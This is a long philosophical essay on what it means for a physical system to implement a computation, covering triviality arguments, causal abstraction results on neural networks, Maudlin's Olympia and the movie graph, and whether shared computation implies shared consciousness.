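Under this mapping, the empty scale computes that seventeen is prime. The mapping meets all of Chalmers's conditions. Each digit has its own region, and the pointer would move to a position that maps to the right answer whichever weights we put on the pan. The computation has only one step, but a different mapping would let the same scale compute any other yes-or-no function of eight digits. Yet the scale only adds up weights, and whoever wrote the mapping had to work out in advance which numbers are prime.

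Mallah also objects to using regions of space to define implementation. He thinks implementation is a mathematical notion, so its definition should not rely on a particular physical property such as location or energy.

### Mallah's two rules

The trouble with the scale is that its pointer carries too much information. When a real prime tester has finished, its output contains the answer and no longer the number. The pointer keeps the number and leaves it to the mapping to find the answer. Mallah's rules therefore limit what the physical states behind a substate may reveal:

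- **The past.** Someone who knows the physical state behind a substate, and knows how the system works, must not be able to work out the earlier substates that determined it, except where the substate's own value already gives them away.
- **The present.** The physical variables behind one substate must not reveal the values of other substates at the same moment.

The scale breaks the rule about the past. The answer "prime" alone leaves 54 candidates, the primes below 256. But a pointer at 2 grams shows that only the 2-gram weight is on the pan, so the number must have been nineteen.

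The rule about the present is needed when a single physical quantity stands in for many substates. Suppose we replace the eight weights with one lump that weighs a whole number of grams from 1 to 256, and the pointer with a lamp that lights when the lump weighs 54 grams or less. We map the 54 lightest lumps to the 54 primes and the other 202 lumps to the remaining numbers, again written as eight binary digits. The lamp now lights exactly when the number is prime and reveals nothing else about the number, so this mapping obeys the rule about the past. But all eight digits depend on the weight of the same lump, so anyone who knows the weight behind one digit knows the other seven, which the rule about the present forbids.

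The rules also exclude the clock and dial, because every past and present state can be worked out from their combined positions. The rules still allow one harmless case, in which a steadily advancing clock implements the automaton that alternates forever between two states. This was Putnam's first example. Mallah accepts it because the alternating state could not serve as an input to any more interesting computation unless something in the clock actually alternated.

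Mallah admits that the rules are too strict as they stand, and he adds exceptions. For example, if exactly one lamp in a grid is lit, a mapping might treat that lamp's row and column as the two substates of a computation. Both substates depend on all the lamps, so the rule about the present forbids the mapping, even though rows and columns are real and distinct features of the grid. But swapping whole rows would not change the lit lamp's column, so Mallah's exception lets us ignore information about rows when we apply the rule to the column.

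Mallah makes another exception for fine detail, because the exact voltage on a wire may carry a slight trace of earlier inputs even if the rest of the circuit ignores it. We can divide the voltages into ranges that each map to one digit, and treat each range as a single value when we apply the rules. The scale still fails the rules, because its "prime" positions are scattered among the others. For example, 0 grams maps to "prime" and 1 gram does not, so the range around 0 contains only the empty pan, and we can still work out the number from the range.

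He also considers letting a circuit's wiring, as well as its physical layout, determine how its substates are arranged. He warns that anyone who allows this must check that trivial systems don't once again count as implementations.

### Mechanisms and descriptions

Mallah tests mappings mathematically, while Piccinini, in his *mechanistic account*, starts with the object and asks whether it is the right kind of mechanism. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* explains that, on this account, a computing system is an organised mechanism that manipulates states according to rules that would apply equally to states made of another material. We can choose which digit to call "0" and which to call "1", but the mechanism determines which voltages count as the same digit, because its other parts either respond to those voltages in the same way or don't.

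This seems to give the right result for the scale. No part of the scale responds one way to 0, 2 and 6 grams and another way to 1, 3 and 4 grams, so "prime" is not one of its states. If someone connected the pointer to a device that rang a bell only at the prime positions, the whole arrangement would test for primes, but the added device would do the testing. The account gives less guidance on which level of detail matters when a mechanism has several, as a brain does. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* therefore adds that the explainer's interests cannot settle this.

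Rescorla calls his view of models as descriptions *descriptivism*, and he uses a parable to show what it excludes. An architect orders an elevator that follows the four-state controller described earlier. The engineer delivers a stationary box with the right buttons, a working door and a red light that switches on or off whenever the elevator should have changed floors. Every transition in the model has a counterpart in the box, so the engineer has done the job on a purely structural account, but the architect fires him because the box doesn't move between floors.

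A computational functionalist about the mind has to hold that only the pattern matters. Rescorla concedes that when a model's states are just positions in a pattern, his account needs the same additional rules as everybody else's. He lists correct counterfactuals, separate parts, uniform mechanisms, and physical states that are "natural" rather than gerrymandered. Several philosophers favour the naturalness requirement, although it is difficult to distinguish natural states from gerrymandered ones objectively.

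Descriptivism also covers models that mention what a system's states represent, and these are even less useful to a functionalist. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that counts in tens and the other in a society that counts in thirteens. Given "115" and "20", both print "15". In base ten, this is the correct remainder of 115 divided by 20. In base thirteen, the same numerals mean 187, 26 and 18, and the remainder should be 5, so only the first machine follows the instruction to compute remainders. If having a mind depended on a computation of this kind, two physical duplicates could differ mentally because their neighbours wrote numbers differently, and physicalism rules that out.

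### Two criteria and three tiers

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* proposes two conditions that a computational property must meet if consciousness is to depend on it.

C1, *system-intrinsic instantiation*, requires the property to stay the same when we rename the system's variables without changing how they behave. Likewise, a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the x-axis and y-axis.

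C2, *causal-dynamical organisation under intervention*, requires the property to belong to an organised space of possible states whose variables constrain one another. That organisation must also show in how the system responds when someone changes a variable.

C2 accounts for most of the exclusions. A recording of a network's activity fails because changing one moment of the recording does not have the effects that the same change would have had in the network. A lookup table, which stores an output for every input, fails because it lacks the network's internal organisation, even if its outputs always match the network's. A bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, responds reliably to intervention but fails because it has only one relevant variable, with no others for it to constrain or be constrained by.

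A small *attractor network*, whose units influence one another until they settle into one of several stored patterns, passes both tests. A small disturbance dies away, while a large enough one moves the network to a different pattern. The paper does not suggest that such a network is conscious, since the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

To answer the objection that every description of a system depends on an observer, the paper divides the work of identifying a computation into three tiers:

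| Tier | What someone chooses | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | names for states, such as "1" or "prime" | convention |
| Partition | the system's boundary, its variables and the allowed interventions | theory, checked against the effects of interventions |
| Grain | the level of detail at which to describe the states | the system's own transitions, given a partition and a criterion |

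One criterion for choosing the grain is *effective information*. Under this criterion, we use the level of detail at which we learn the most about the system's next state by setting its current one.

Mallah's scale is a hard case for the middle tier. According to the paper, a partition can be wrong either because interventions don't have the effects it predicts or because it hides stable relations that a rival partition captures. Sorting the pointer's positions into "prime" and "not prime" correctly predicts the result of every change to the weights, so this partition could be ruled out only on the second ground, with the sum of the weights as the rival. C2 might also exclude the scale, since the pointer doesn't act back on the weights, but it would arguably also exclude a genuine prime-testing circuit in which signals only travel forwards.

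The paper acknowledges that a system's transitions determine the grain only after someone has chosen a partition and a criterion. Different criteria can select different grains in the same system, and the choice among criteria depends on what one takes consciousness to be. A functionalist would therefore need a theory of consciousness before using a theory of implementation to learn which of a brain's computations matter.

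### A test on artificial neural networks

Researchers can inspect and alter every state of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Such a network consists of layers of simple units, each computing a number from the numbers in the previous layer. Researchers who want to know which algorithm a network has learned have to decide which mappings to allow, which is a practical form of the philosophers' problem.

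Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer an exact version of the idea that an implementation mirrors the causal structure of a computation. They describe the network and the algorithm as *causal models*, meaning sets of variables with a rule for how each depends on others. An *intervention* overrides some of these rules, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value. The central condition is:

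τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H the algorithm, and *i* an intervention on the network. ω maps *i* to the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's values. The equation means we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its values, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it.

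Their running example is a task psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Trained networks usually spread such results over many units, so Geiger and colleagues allow a *translation*, a one-to-one rewriting of the network's values as new variables, before grouping variables. In earlier work on a trained network, they could find the pair-by-pair algorithm only after rotating the space of its unit values.

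Under one translation, a small circuit of theirs implements the pair-by-pair algorithm even though no part of it compares the second pair. The circuit compares the first pair and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. The translation defines a new variable as the result of comparing these two outputs with each other, and this variable always has the value that comparing the second pair would have given.

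In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if we allow every translation, any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for it, given some modest assumptions. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in the right order, each layer must be able to produce every output, no layer may lose information about the input, and the possible inputs must be listable, as strings of text are. Putnam's proof covered only one run, but this theorem also covers interventions, so requiring the mapping to hold under counterfactuals does not block it. Because no layer loses information about the input, every layer is an input memory in Chalmers's sense, and the translation can do the remaining computation.

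The researchers also tested how easily a computer can find such translations. They run the network on two inputs and copy the part of the network's state that supposedly holds an intermediate result from one run into the other. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm's would. The score is the percentage of correct outputs on examples that the researchers did not use to fit the translation.

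A small three-layer network gave the right answer on the task with two pairs more than 99% of the time. With rotations, the score for the pair-by-pair algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take as evidence about where the network stores its comparisons. That apparent evidence disappeared with more flexible, non-linear translations, because the score was close to perfect in every layer. Even an untrained network with random connections scored over 80%.

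The other task used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each sentence names two people and then has one give something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm tracks the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned the task. With flexible translations, randomly initialised models of every size scored 100%, but with rotations, only the fully trained 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect score.

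The theorem does not apply to a network that cannot do the task, so it does not explain these scores. The translation must have learned to do the task itself, using the network as little more than a record of the sentence. The translation contained the computation, as does the table of primes that accompanies Mallah's scale.

However, an algorithm that starts by copying the first object scored only about 50% under every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translations were not powerful enough in this case. In the language task, translations fitted on one set of names did badly on sentences with different names. These failures fit Geiger and colleagues' description of the required interventions as strikingly difficult to find better than the main results do.

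Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that allowing only rotations or other linear maps is not safe either. They imagine a competent English language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a unit that records whether the subject is male (−1) or female (+1) and has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. They then treat the direction halfway between this unit and the direction in which the model encodes number as a single variable. Copying that variable from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man shifts both the gender unit and the number direction by 1. If the shift is large enough, the verb changes from "is" to "are", and the model appears to implement an absurd rule that female subjects take plural verbs.

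They call such a variable a *parasite feature*. Half of it detects something, the other half influences the output, and only the mapping connects the two. They searched real models with linear maps and found parasite features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Passing a counterfactual test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even under a simple mapping, because the intervention may work through a path that the system doesn't otherwise use.

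Mallah's rule about the past would exclude many of these mappings, but it is too strict. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, newly initialized language models of the usual design almost certainly lose no information about their input. Read strictly, the rule would then prevent such a model from implementing any computation that discards information. Mallah's ranges might help, but he illustrates them with a single pointer, and a network layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions in which to draw them.

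Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition, under which a system implements an algorithm whenever some translation gives complete control over the system in terms of that algorithm. But they think many such implementations explain nothing. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do with new inputs or after further training, so the right limits on mappings depend on what someone wants to explain.

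This is a reasonable policy for research, but it doesn't help computational functionalists. If every implementation counts, then on their view the spurious ones produce minds too, and whether something is in pain cannot depend on what anyone wants to explain. Success on new inputs also doesn't rule out the theorem's translations, because they are correct for all inputs by construction. The failure with new names shows only that the researchers' search, given a limited set of names, did not find such a translation.

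### What remains undecided

Even a rule that excluded every spurious mapping could leave several computations in one system. Shagrir's electronic gates perform one series of logical operations if only high voltages count as 1, and another if middle voltages do too. Both interpretations fail if Mallah's rule about the past is applied strictly. For example, we can infer from a low output of gate P that both inputs were low, but we can't infer this from the digit 0 alone when only high voltages count as 1. Mallah's exception for ranges allows both interpretations, however, because each divides the voltages into one lower and one upper range. A mechanist might reply that the gates distinguish three ranges and so really run a single three-valued computation, but would need a reason to disregard the two-valued interpretations, which also describe the gates correctly.

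If Shagrir is right that a large machine made of such gates could run two automata that each suffice for a mind, none of these rules determines whether it has one mind or two. Chalmers accepts that there could be two. He proposes ascribing mental properties to a pair, a physical system and an automaton it implements, so that one system can belong to several pairs. He expects the same of a future computer that runs two complex AI programs at once. He also uses the idea against Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program's instructions. The person's brain implements one automaton and the marks on paper implement another, so the person's failure to understand Chinese does not show that nothing in the room understands it.

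The proposals also differ on how strict a rule should be. Mallah suggests different criteria for different purposes, and allows that a theory of the human mind may need one designed for analog processes. The philosopher Derek Shiller surveys further constraints and argues for a form of *integrity*, which requires whatever fills the roles in a mind to correspond straightforwardly to the system's material parts. That would exclude many gerrymandered mappings, but also some systems that functionalists have usually wanted to include, since software often does not correspond so simply to hardware.

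No proposal is generally accepted. Rescorla writes that nobody, including Chalmers, has definitively resolved the worries about triviality, and the results on neural networks have since made them harder to dismiss. Most of the proposals require correct counterfactuals. Some philosophers reject even that requirement, because they doubt that what a system would have done in other circumstances can affect what it experiences now.

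## Whether parts that never act can matter to a mind

As Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, these doubts about counterfactuals arise because whether a system computes depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. They take an example from Klein's *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*. An anaesthetic presumably works by silencing neurons that would otherwise have fired. Nobody would expect a drug to remove consciousness if it acted only on neurons that were going to stay silent anyway.

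### Equal inputs to OR and AND

*The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2016) gives a small example of how two programs can differ although the same things happen in both. Program A applies OR to two one-bit registers, and program B applies AND.

| Registers | Result of A (OR) | Result of B (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

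If the registers hold equal digits, A and B leave the machine in the same state. They differ only in the last two rows, which never come up. (The match covers the contents of the registers, not everything in the machine, since a real OR gate and a real AND gate contain different arrangements of transistors.)

Standish uses the example to separate two principles. The computational principle is that programs produce the same experience if they would behave alike for every input. This leaves open whether A and B produce the same experience. The physical principle, which Standish thinks materialists must accept, is that two machines have the same experience if they pass through the same states. The principles don't conflict here, because a functionalist can say that A and B happen to produce the same experience. A conflict requires two machines that do exactly the same things, but only one of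 which runs a program suitable for a mind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin designed such a pair.

### Maudlin's three claims

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that a computational theory of consciousness is committed to the first two of these claims, and that they conflict with the third:

1. *Sufficiency.* For any conscious state, there is a program, a tape and a sequence of machine states such that every machine that runs the program on that tape through that sequence has the conscious state while doing so.
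2. *Necessity.* A system has a conscious state only if it performs a nontrivial computation.
3. *Supervenience.* Two systems engaged in exactly the same physical activity during a period have the same experience, if any, during that period.

Maudlin's supervenience thesis goes further than physicalism because it leaves out parts that are standing still, which an exact physical duplicate of a person would include. He supports it by pointing out that experiences occur at particular times. A toothache at 12:05 is complete at 12:05, and researchers can produce a pain at a given time by stimulating the brain at that time. If the thesis is right, an inert object that has no physical effect on a brain can neither start nor stop a pain.

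Maudlin asks how little a machine can do while still running a conscious program. His argument doesn't depend on what the machine is made of. He finds it incomprehensible that pulses of water in pipes could produce a toothache, but no more so than that pulses along neurons do. He also rules out trivial implementations, such as treating a rock sitting on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 as one state and the same rock during the next minute as another. Klein points out that Maudlin grants that suitable counterfactual conditions stop rocks from running every program. The argument is therefore a problem even for functionalists who have already dealt with Putnam's.

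### From Klara to Olympia

Maudlin begins with a machine called Klara that runs the conscious program. It can be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0.

The troughs can stand in any order as long as Klara has a map of them. If the program returns to an earlier trough, a pipe can join that trough to a second one elsewhere, so that the two always hold the same digit. Maudlin uses both options to line up the troughs in the order Klara will visit them on one particular run, so that she moves from left to right throughout that run.

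A toy program can stand in for Klara's program, though it is much too simple for a mind. It keeps track of whether the number of full troughs so far is even (S1) or odd (S2). At each trough, it updates the count, then makes the trough full if the count is odd or empty if it is even.

| Trough | Water on arrival | Klara's state on arrival | What Klara does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | S1 | leaves it full |
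| 2 | empty | S2 | fills it |
| 3 | full | S2 | drains it |
| 4 | empty | S1 | leaves it empty |

The new machine, Olympia, is named after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*. At first its only moving part is an armature, an arm that carries a hose along the row of troughs. A barrier deflects the water from any trough that should stay as it is. To drain a trough, the arm knocks a rod that pulls out the plug. For the toy tape, the arm leaves trough 1 alone, fills trough 2, drains trough 3 and leaves trough 4 alone, just as Klara would.

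But the arm would do the same whatever the troughs held. If trough 2 had been full, Klara would have drained it, left trough 3 full and filled trough 4, but the arm would have got all three wrong. Maudlin says that the arm processes no information, and that the only computation anyone could ascribe to it is a constant function, which gives the same output for every input. By the necessity claim, the arm has no experience.

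Maudlin then adds the missing counterfactuals. Each trough gets a float, which a latch holds at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The passing arm briefly releases the latch. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays put. Otherwise it rises or falls, pulling a chain that removes a block of wood from the gears of a complete copy of Klara. That copy is already in the state Klara would have been in on reaching that trough. It takes over the program from there, and another chain stops the arm. Maudlin uses one copy for each trough on the run, plus one to carry on when the arm reaches the end, so the toy version needs five.

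Olympia now counts as being in S2 if a running copy of Klara is in S2, or if the arm is running and is over trough 2 or trough 3. The definition of S1 has the same form. With these definitions, every rule of Klara's program is true of Olympia for every possible tape. The sufficiency claim then implies that Olympia has whatever experience Klara has on this run.

When Olympia runs on the original tape, however, the arm moves, the latches open and close, and the water flows, but no float changes position. The chains hang slack and the copies of Klara stand still.

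Maudlin's last step is to hang a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy, touching nothing. If a float ever pulled out a wooden block, the gears would now turn slightly and jam on the metal. The copies can no longer take over, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and Maudlin infers that it has no experience. Yet the arm, the latches and the water do what they did before. Adding or removing the metal would therefore turn a toothache off or on without changing anything the machine does. Rust could have the same effect if it weakened the chains a little on every run. Eventually they would be weak enough to snap if a float pulled them, and on that run the toothache should suddenly be missing.

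A functionalist might answer that a difference in counterfactuals automatically makes the physical process different. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball table. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes the path it would have taken after some other pushes, but the ball still takes the same actual path for the same reasons, so the physical process is unchanged.

Maudlin also applies the point to brains. Suppose a future scanner records the activity of every neuron, and two recordings of the same person match exactly. Between the recordings, someone cut a connection that played no part in the activity either time. Researchers would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times, but he thinks a computational theorist has to leave open the possibility that the person was conscious only the first time.

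Maudlin allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, provided that its parts actually affect one another as neurons do. A slack chain carries information, since it would have moved if the water had been different, but nothing passes along it. He thinks computational theorists were wrong to replace causes with information in this sense. A computational structure may still be necessary for a mind, as long as the active parts themselves support the counterfactuals.

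He extends the argument to intelligence and understanding, which look more like standing abilities than events. An Olympia programmed to speak would mean what it said only with the metal out of the way, even though it would produce the same words in the same way with the metal in place. This extension is less convincing because whether a student understood a question, unlike whether her tooth hurts, does seem to depend partly on how she would have answered a slightly different question.

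### The movie graph argument

Bruno Marchal, who first published his argument in French, reaches a similar conflict by way of a film. Standish describes the steps:

1. A network of simple units, embedded in a glass plate, runs a conscious computation by exchanging flashes of light.
2. A camera films the whole run.
3. Someone cuts some of the links between units and projects the film onto the plate, so that each unit still lights up at the right moment.
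4. Once the film supplies all the activity, the plate has no causal role, so we can remove it and keep only the film and the projector.
5. The projector's lamp now has no causal role either, so we can switch it off. What remains is a strip of film moving through a machine.
6. Motion is relative, so a moving film is equivalent to a film at rest with an observer moving past it.

If the same physical activity always brings the same experience, the film would be conscious exactly when an observer moves relative to it. Marchal takes this absurdity to show that computationalism and materialism are incompatible. (It forms one step in a longer argument, which also uses a program that runs all programs, the universal dovetailer.)

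Standish thinks the film's origin weakens the argument. Someone had to record the original run, and a different conscious moment would have left a different film. The experience and the recording are therefore partly dependent, although the experience would have lost nothing if nobody had filmed it. Marchal tries to avoid this by asking what experience occurs at the time and place of the replay. Standish answers that showing the film at some time and place doesn't tie the experience to them, and that the experience depends only on the original computation.

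If Standish's reply is right, what happens now does not settle what experience occurs now, because a thing's history also matters. Suppose a faulty machine produced an identical strip of film by chance. There would be no original computation for the experience to belong to, and Standish's reply leaves open what happens when someone projects the film.

A functionalist can more easily escape the argument by stopping at step 3. Cutting the links removes real causes as well as counterfactuals, since the units no longer light one another up. Maudlin makes this point about a story by Arnold Zuboff, in which someone scatters a brain's neurons across the universe and attaches a cartridge to each that makes it fire on schedule. In the intact brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had stayed silent. In the scattered brain, B fires regardless, so the neurons no longer run the program and a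 computational theorist can deny that any experience remains. In the mailing-list post *Re: Implementation*, Mallah (1999) also denies that a recording computes. His example is a sheet showing every bit of a computation at every step, with a moving bar that marks the current row. The bar does almost nothing, so if its movement were enough for computation, there would be little reason to deny that a still picture is conscious. Olympia is harder to dismiss than a film because its counterfactuals are correct.

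### Whether Olympia runs the right kind of computation

One way to save the theory is to deny that Olympia runs the program when its arm moves along the troughs. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that a machine computes only if its input is an active cause of what it does, and that Olympia fails this condition. The arm does move along the row whatever is in the troughs. But the input still has some effect, since a float that starts raised stays up only because of the water under it.

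In *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), Klein concedes that Olympia computes but classes it as an *oracle machine*, or O-machine. This is a Turing machine with an extra basic operation that delivers answers the machine did not work out. Alan Turing introduced the idea to study problems that ordinary Turing machines cannot solve, but an oracle can also deliver the results of an ordinary computation that someone ran earlier, which is how Standish summarizes Olympia's oracle.

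Klein relies on an interventionist account, on which a machine's basic operations are the smallest places where someone could step in and change what it does. On this account, a machine that only reproduces a series of changes set in advance is an oracle machine, even if it would have behaved like a Turing machine on other inputs. The toy example helps show why. When Klara is at trough 3, we can change its state from S2 to S1, and it will leave the trough full instead of draining it. The arm has no such setting at trough 3. We could only move it to a different trough or start up one of the copies. Klein concludes that facts about Olympia don't threaten philosophical arguments about Turing machines and their equivalents.

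Mallah's rule that a state must not reveal too much about earlier states also seems to exclude Olympia, although he does not use it for this purpose. If the arm is still running when it reaches trough 3, then trough 1 must have been full and trough 2 empty, or a float would have stopped it. This is more than can be inferred from the state S2 alone.

All these replies reject the sufficiency claim as Maudlin states it, since he counts any machine with the right transitions as running the program. A functionalist can give up that version of the claim. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions and Mallah's rules already go beyond correct transitions, and requiring the right basic operations would be a similar addition. But giving it up brings functionalism closer to Maudlin's own position, that the causes at work inside a machine matter as well as the pattern of its states.

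These replies also don't address the cut connection in the brain, because a brain is not a replaying machine and its inputs actively cause what it does. Some parts stay idle in any run of a complicated program, and jamming them changes what the system would have done in other circumstances without changing what it does. Olympia is an extreme case in which almost every part is idle, so a functionalist who excludes Olympia still has to say whether the idle parts of an ordinary brain contribute to its present experience.

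### Accepting that idle parts matter

Mallah accepts that parts that never act can matter to a mind. He argues that a gear that stands still obeys the same laws as one that turns, and that force equals mass times acceleration even when the forces on the gear cancel out. The idle gear therefore has if-then properties. For example, it would turn if something pushed it. Mallah thinks such properties, along with feedback loops, are the kind of thing one would expect to matter for consciousness. Nobody can check whether any system other than their own brain is conscious, so he regards the dispute as one intuition against another.

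This reply denies Maudlin's supervenience thesis but not physicalism. The piece of metal between the gears is a physical object, so Olympia with the metal is not a physical duplicate of Olympia without it, and physicalism allows the two to differ mentally. The same distinction helps answer Mark Bishop's objection that a theory based on counterfactuals cannot be physicalist because counterfactual properties are not physical. The talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* also rejects this objection. Even Maudlin says that counterfactuals depend on a system's entire physical state.

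Pruss (2024), in *Supervenience and counterfactuals*, disputes this. Striking a match causes a fire, and without the strike there would have been no fire. Pruss imagines a second, physically identical world with a spirit who wants the fire and would have started it by a miracle if the match had stayed unlit. The spirit never acts, so the two worlds are still physically the same, but the counterfactual is true only in the first. Pruss concludes that a mind cannot both depend on counterfactuals and supervene on the physical. Physicalists can reply that they meant to compare only purely physical worlds. They can also define the relevant counterfactuals by what the match and the air would do if left alone, in which case the spirit makes no difference.

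The more serious problem is explaining how idle parts could matter to experience. Mallah shows that they have properties, but not how those properties could affect what someone feels at a moment when the parts aren't being used. Campero and colleagues cite Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman, who think that anyone who makes experience depend on potential activity must explain how it does so. Functionalists are not the only ones who need such an explanation, because integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a physical system's causal structure and not to its program, also counts inactive elements. An idle part can carry information, as a zero in a list of numbers does, but Maudlin already granted this for slack chains and denied that it was enough for a toothache.

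(Another reply is that the counterfactuals really happen, in other branches of a quantum universe, so that the copies of Klara are not idle after all.)

### Monitors, fuses and Bob

Functionalists can reduce this difficulty by denying that every idle part matters. Mallah imagines an ordinary computer in a "straightjacket". An external monitor compares the computer's states with a list written beforehand, and would force the computer back onto the list if it departed. It never departs, so the monitor never intervenes. The combined system has the wrong counterfactuals, because it would have followed the list whatever happened, but the computer inside is physically identical to a normal one.

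Mallah's solution is to leave the monitor out of the mapping. The monitor's actions then become a fixed series of inputs to the computer, which happen to change nothing. The computer still runs a program closely related to the original one, and presumably has the same experience. This seems right, and it would also deal with Pruss's spirit, which is a supernatural monitor.

He gives a similar account of parts that would break down in certain states, such as a fuse in an electrical computer that would blow and halt it. On a run that avoids those states, the computer performs what he calls a derailable computation, which can be close enough to the full computation to produce the same experience. This is a good answer to the case of the cut connection. The damaged brain runs a slightly different program from the intact one, but more than one program can be conscious, and nothing in functionalism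 implies that such a small difference removes a mind.

In the 1999 post, Mallah endorsed the same objection to Olympia, which another member of the list had raised. The objection is that putting metal between the gears changes which program Olympia runs, but Maudlin never shows that the new program is unconscious. Mallah describes the new program as one that goes through the original series of states if it starts in one of them, and otherwise halts. The copies of Klara are then irrelevant, and each float only needs to pull a string that stops the arm. He thinks that such a device could be conscious, and that accepting this would not imply that minds are everywhere, because anything so elaborate is unlikely to exist in nature.

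That is hard to accept, because without the copies Olympia resembles a combination lock, which checks each digit against a stored one and stops at the first mismatch. Mallah himself sets a limit that seems to exclude it. He describes a row of switches that holds an input, and a second row whose default setting happens to be the right output for that input. For any other input, the output would be right only if a man called Bob worked out the answer and set the switches, which he won't do. Mallah calls this computation trivial and denies that it is closely related to the real one. Olympia with jammed copies looks much the same, because the arm supplies answers that someone prepared for one tape, and nothing can work out any others. Unlike Bob's switches, Olympia does go through the steps in order and check the water at each, but Mallah gives no exact test for when two computations are closely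 related.

The problem of the switch also arises on a smaller scale. Suppose the string from each float to the arm weakens until it would snap if pulled. The arm would now keep going regardless of what the troughs held, so the machine no longer implements even the program that halts, only the constant function. Yet nothing changes in the run on the original tape. A functionalist has to say either that the arm alone was conscious all along or that consciousness depends on the strength of a slack string. The first answer gives up the counterfactual requirement that kept functionalism from attributing minds to rocks. Mallah's remarks about idle parts commit him to the second.

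The same choice arises in a brain if someone keeps cutting unused connections, or replaces neurons one at a time with parts that replay their output. Since each change is small, a functionalist can say each new program is closely related to the one before it, but by the end almost none of the original counterfactuals are left.

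## Why the same computation might not bring the same mental properties

Suppose someone finds a rule for implementation that excludes the rock, the scale and Olympia, and determines which computations each brain and computer runs. Suppose also that, by this rule, some computer runs exactly the computation that a particular brain runs during a toothache. A functionalist concludes that the computer has a toothache. Neither the belief that minds are physical nor the belief that there are no souls implies this conclusion, though many people accept it because they hold those beliefs.

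### What physicalism leaves open

1. A brain and a computer run the same computation.
2. They differ physically, for example in their materials and in how their parts affect one another.
3. Physicalism guarantees the same mental properties only to exact physical duplicates.
4. Physicalism therefore allows the brain and the computer to differ mentally.

The computer might still have a toothache, but anyone who infers this from the shared computation must also assume that everything a toothache depends on is part of that computation.

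Even if every exact duplicate of a brain has the same mental properties as the original, other systems that run the same computation might not. Similarly, an exact duplicate of a house has the same floor area and loses heat at the same rate, but another house with the same floor area can lose heat more slowly if its walls are thicker.

Arguments against zombies tend to obscure the difference between duplicating a person physically and duplicating only their computation. In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Physicalists reject zombies because the duplicate lacks nothing that the person has. A computer running a person's computation would lack much that the person has, including cells and blood, so someone can consistently rule out zombies and still think that a computer could run the computation without feeling anything.

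The substrate independence of computation can similarly be mistaken for the substrate independence of consciousness. Circuits, clockwork and pebbles on a beach can all carry out the steps of a Turing machine. That makes consciousness substrate independent only if some computation is sufficient for consciousness, which is the point in dispute. Even computation depends partly on its substrate, if it means a particular procedure and not just its result. A ball-and-disk integrator finds the area under a curve by continuously rolling a ball on a turning disk. Someone moving pebbles could approximate the same area very closely, but only by a different procedure. So a computer that reproduces everything a brain does might not satisfy even step 1.

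One argument that the same computation does bring the same mental properties starts from what people say about their experiences. A pain presumably helps to cause the complaints about it, since otherwise it would be a remarkable coincidence that pains and complaints go together. Neurons affect speech only by firing. On this argument, the pain must therefore lie in the pattern of firing, so anything with the same pattern is in pain.

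The last step doesn't follow. In a human, the pain might be the electrochemical process that makes up the neurons' firing, and that process causes the complaint. In the computer, a different process causes the same complaint. The complaints match because a system that runs the same computation has to produce the same output. The argument gives good reason to think that pains have effects, but not that only pains can have those effects.

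### People in place of neurons

In 1978, Block questioned the missing premise with a thought experiment now known as the China brain. The government of China persuades its population, then about a billion people, to spend an hour imitating a mind. Each person has a two-way radio and a few simple instructions for which signals to send in response to those they receive. Together they carry out a person's machine table, and their signals control an artificial body.

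In Block's thought experiment, the people of a nation use radios to play the same roles as the neurons in a brain. If the right computation is sufficient for a toothache, the nation as a whole could have one, in addition to whatever each citizen feels. Block doubted that the nation would feel anything.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give two replies. First, many bizarre systems like the China brain would not have a brain's organization, for instance because events in them are too sparse in time. Second, if such a system did have that organization, its strangeness would be no reason to deny that it has a mind. It is also strange that wet cells exchanging chemicals should feel anything, and we would be wrong to dismiss brains for that reason. The China brain is therefore weak evidence that functionalism is false. It better illustrates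 the gap between computation and mental properties, because a person can know everything about the nation's computation and still wonder whether the nation is in pain.

In 2025, Block argued more specifically that consciousness may require the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, such as ions crossing membranes and chemicals crossing the gaps between cells. If so, a computer could perform all the same computations as a brain and still feel nothing, because it would lack those mechanisms.

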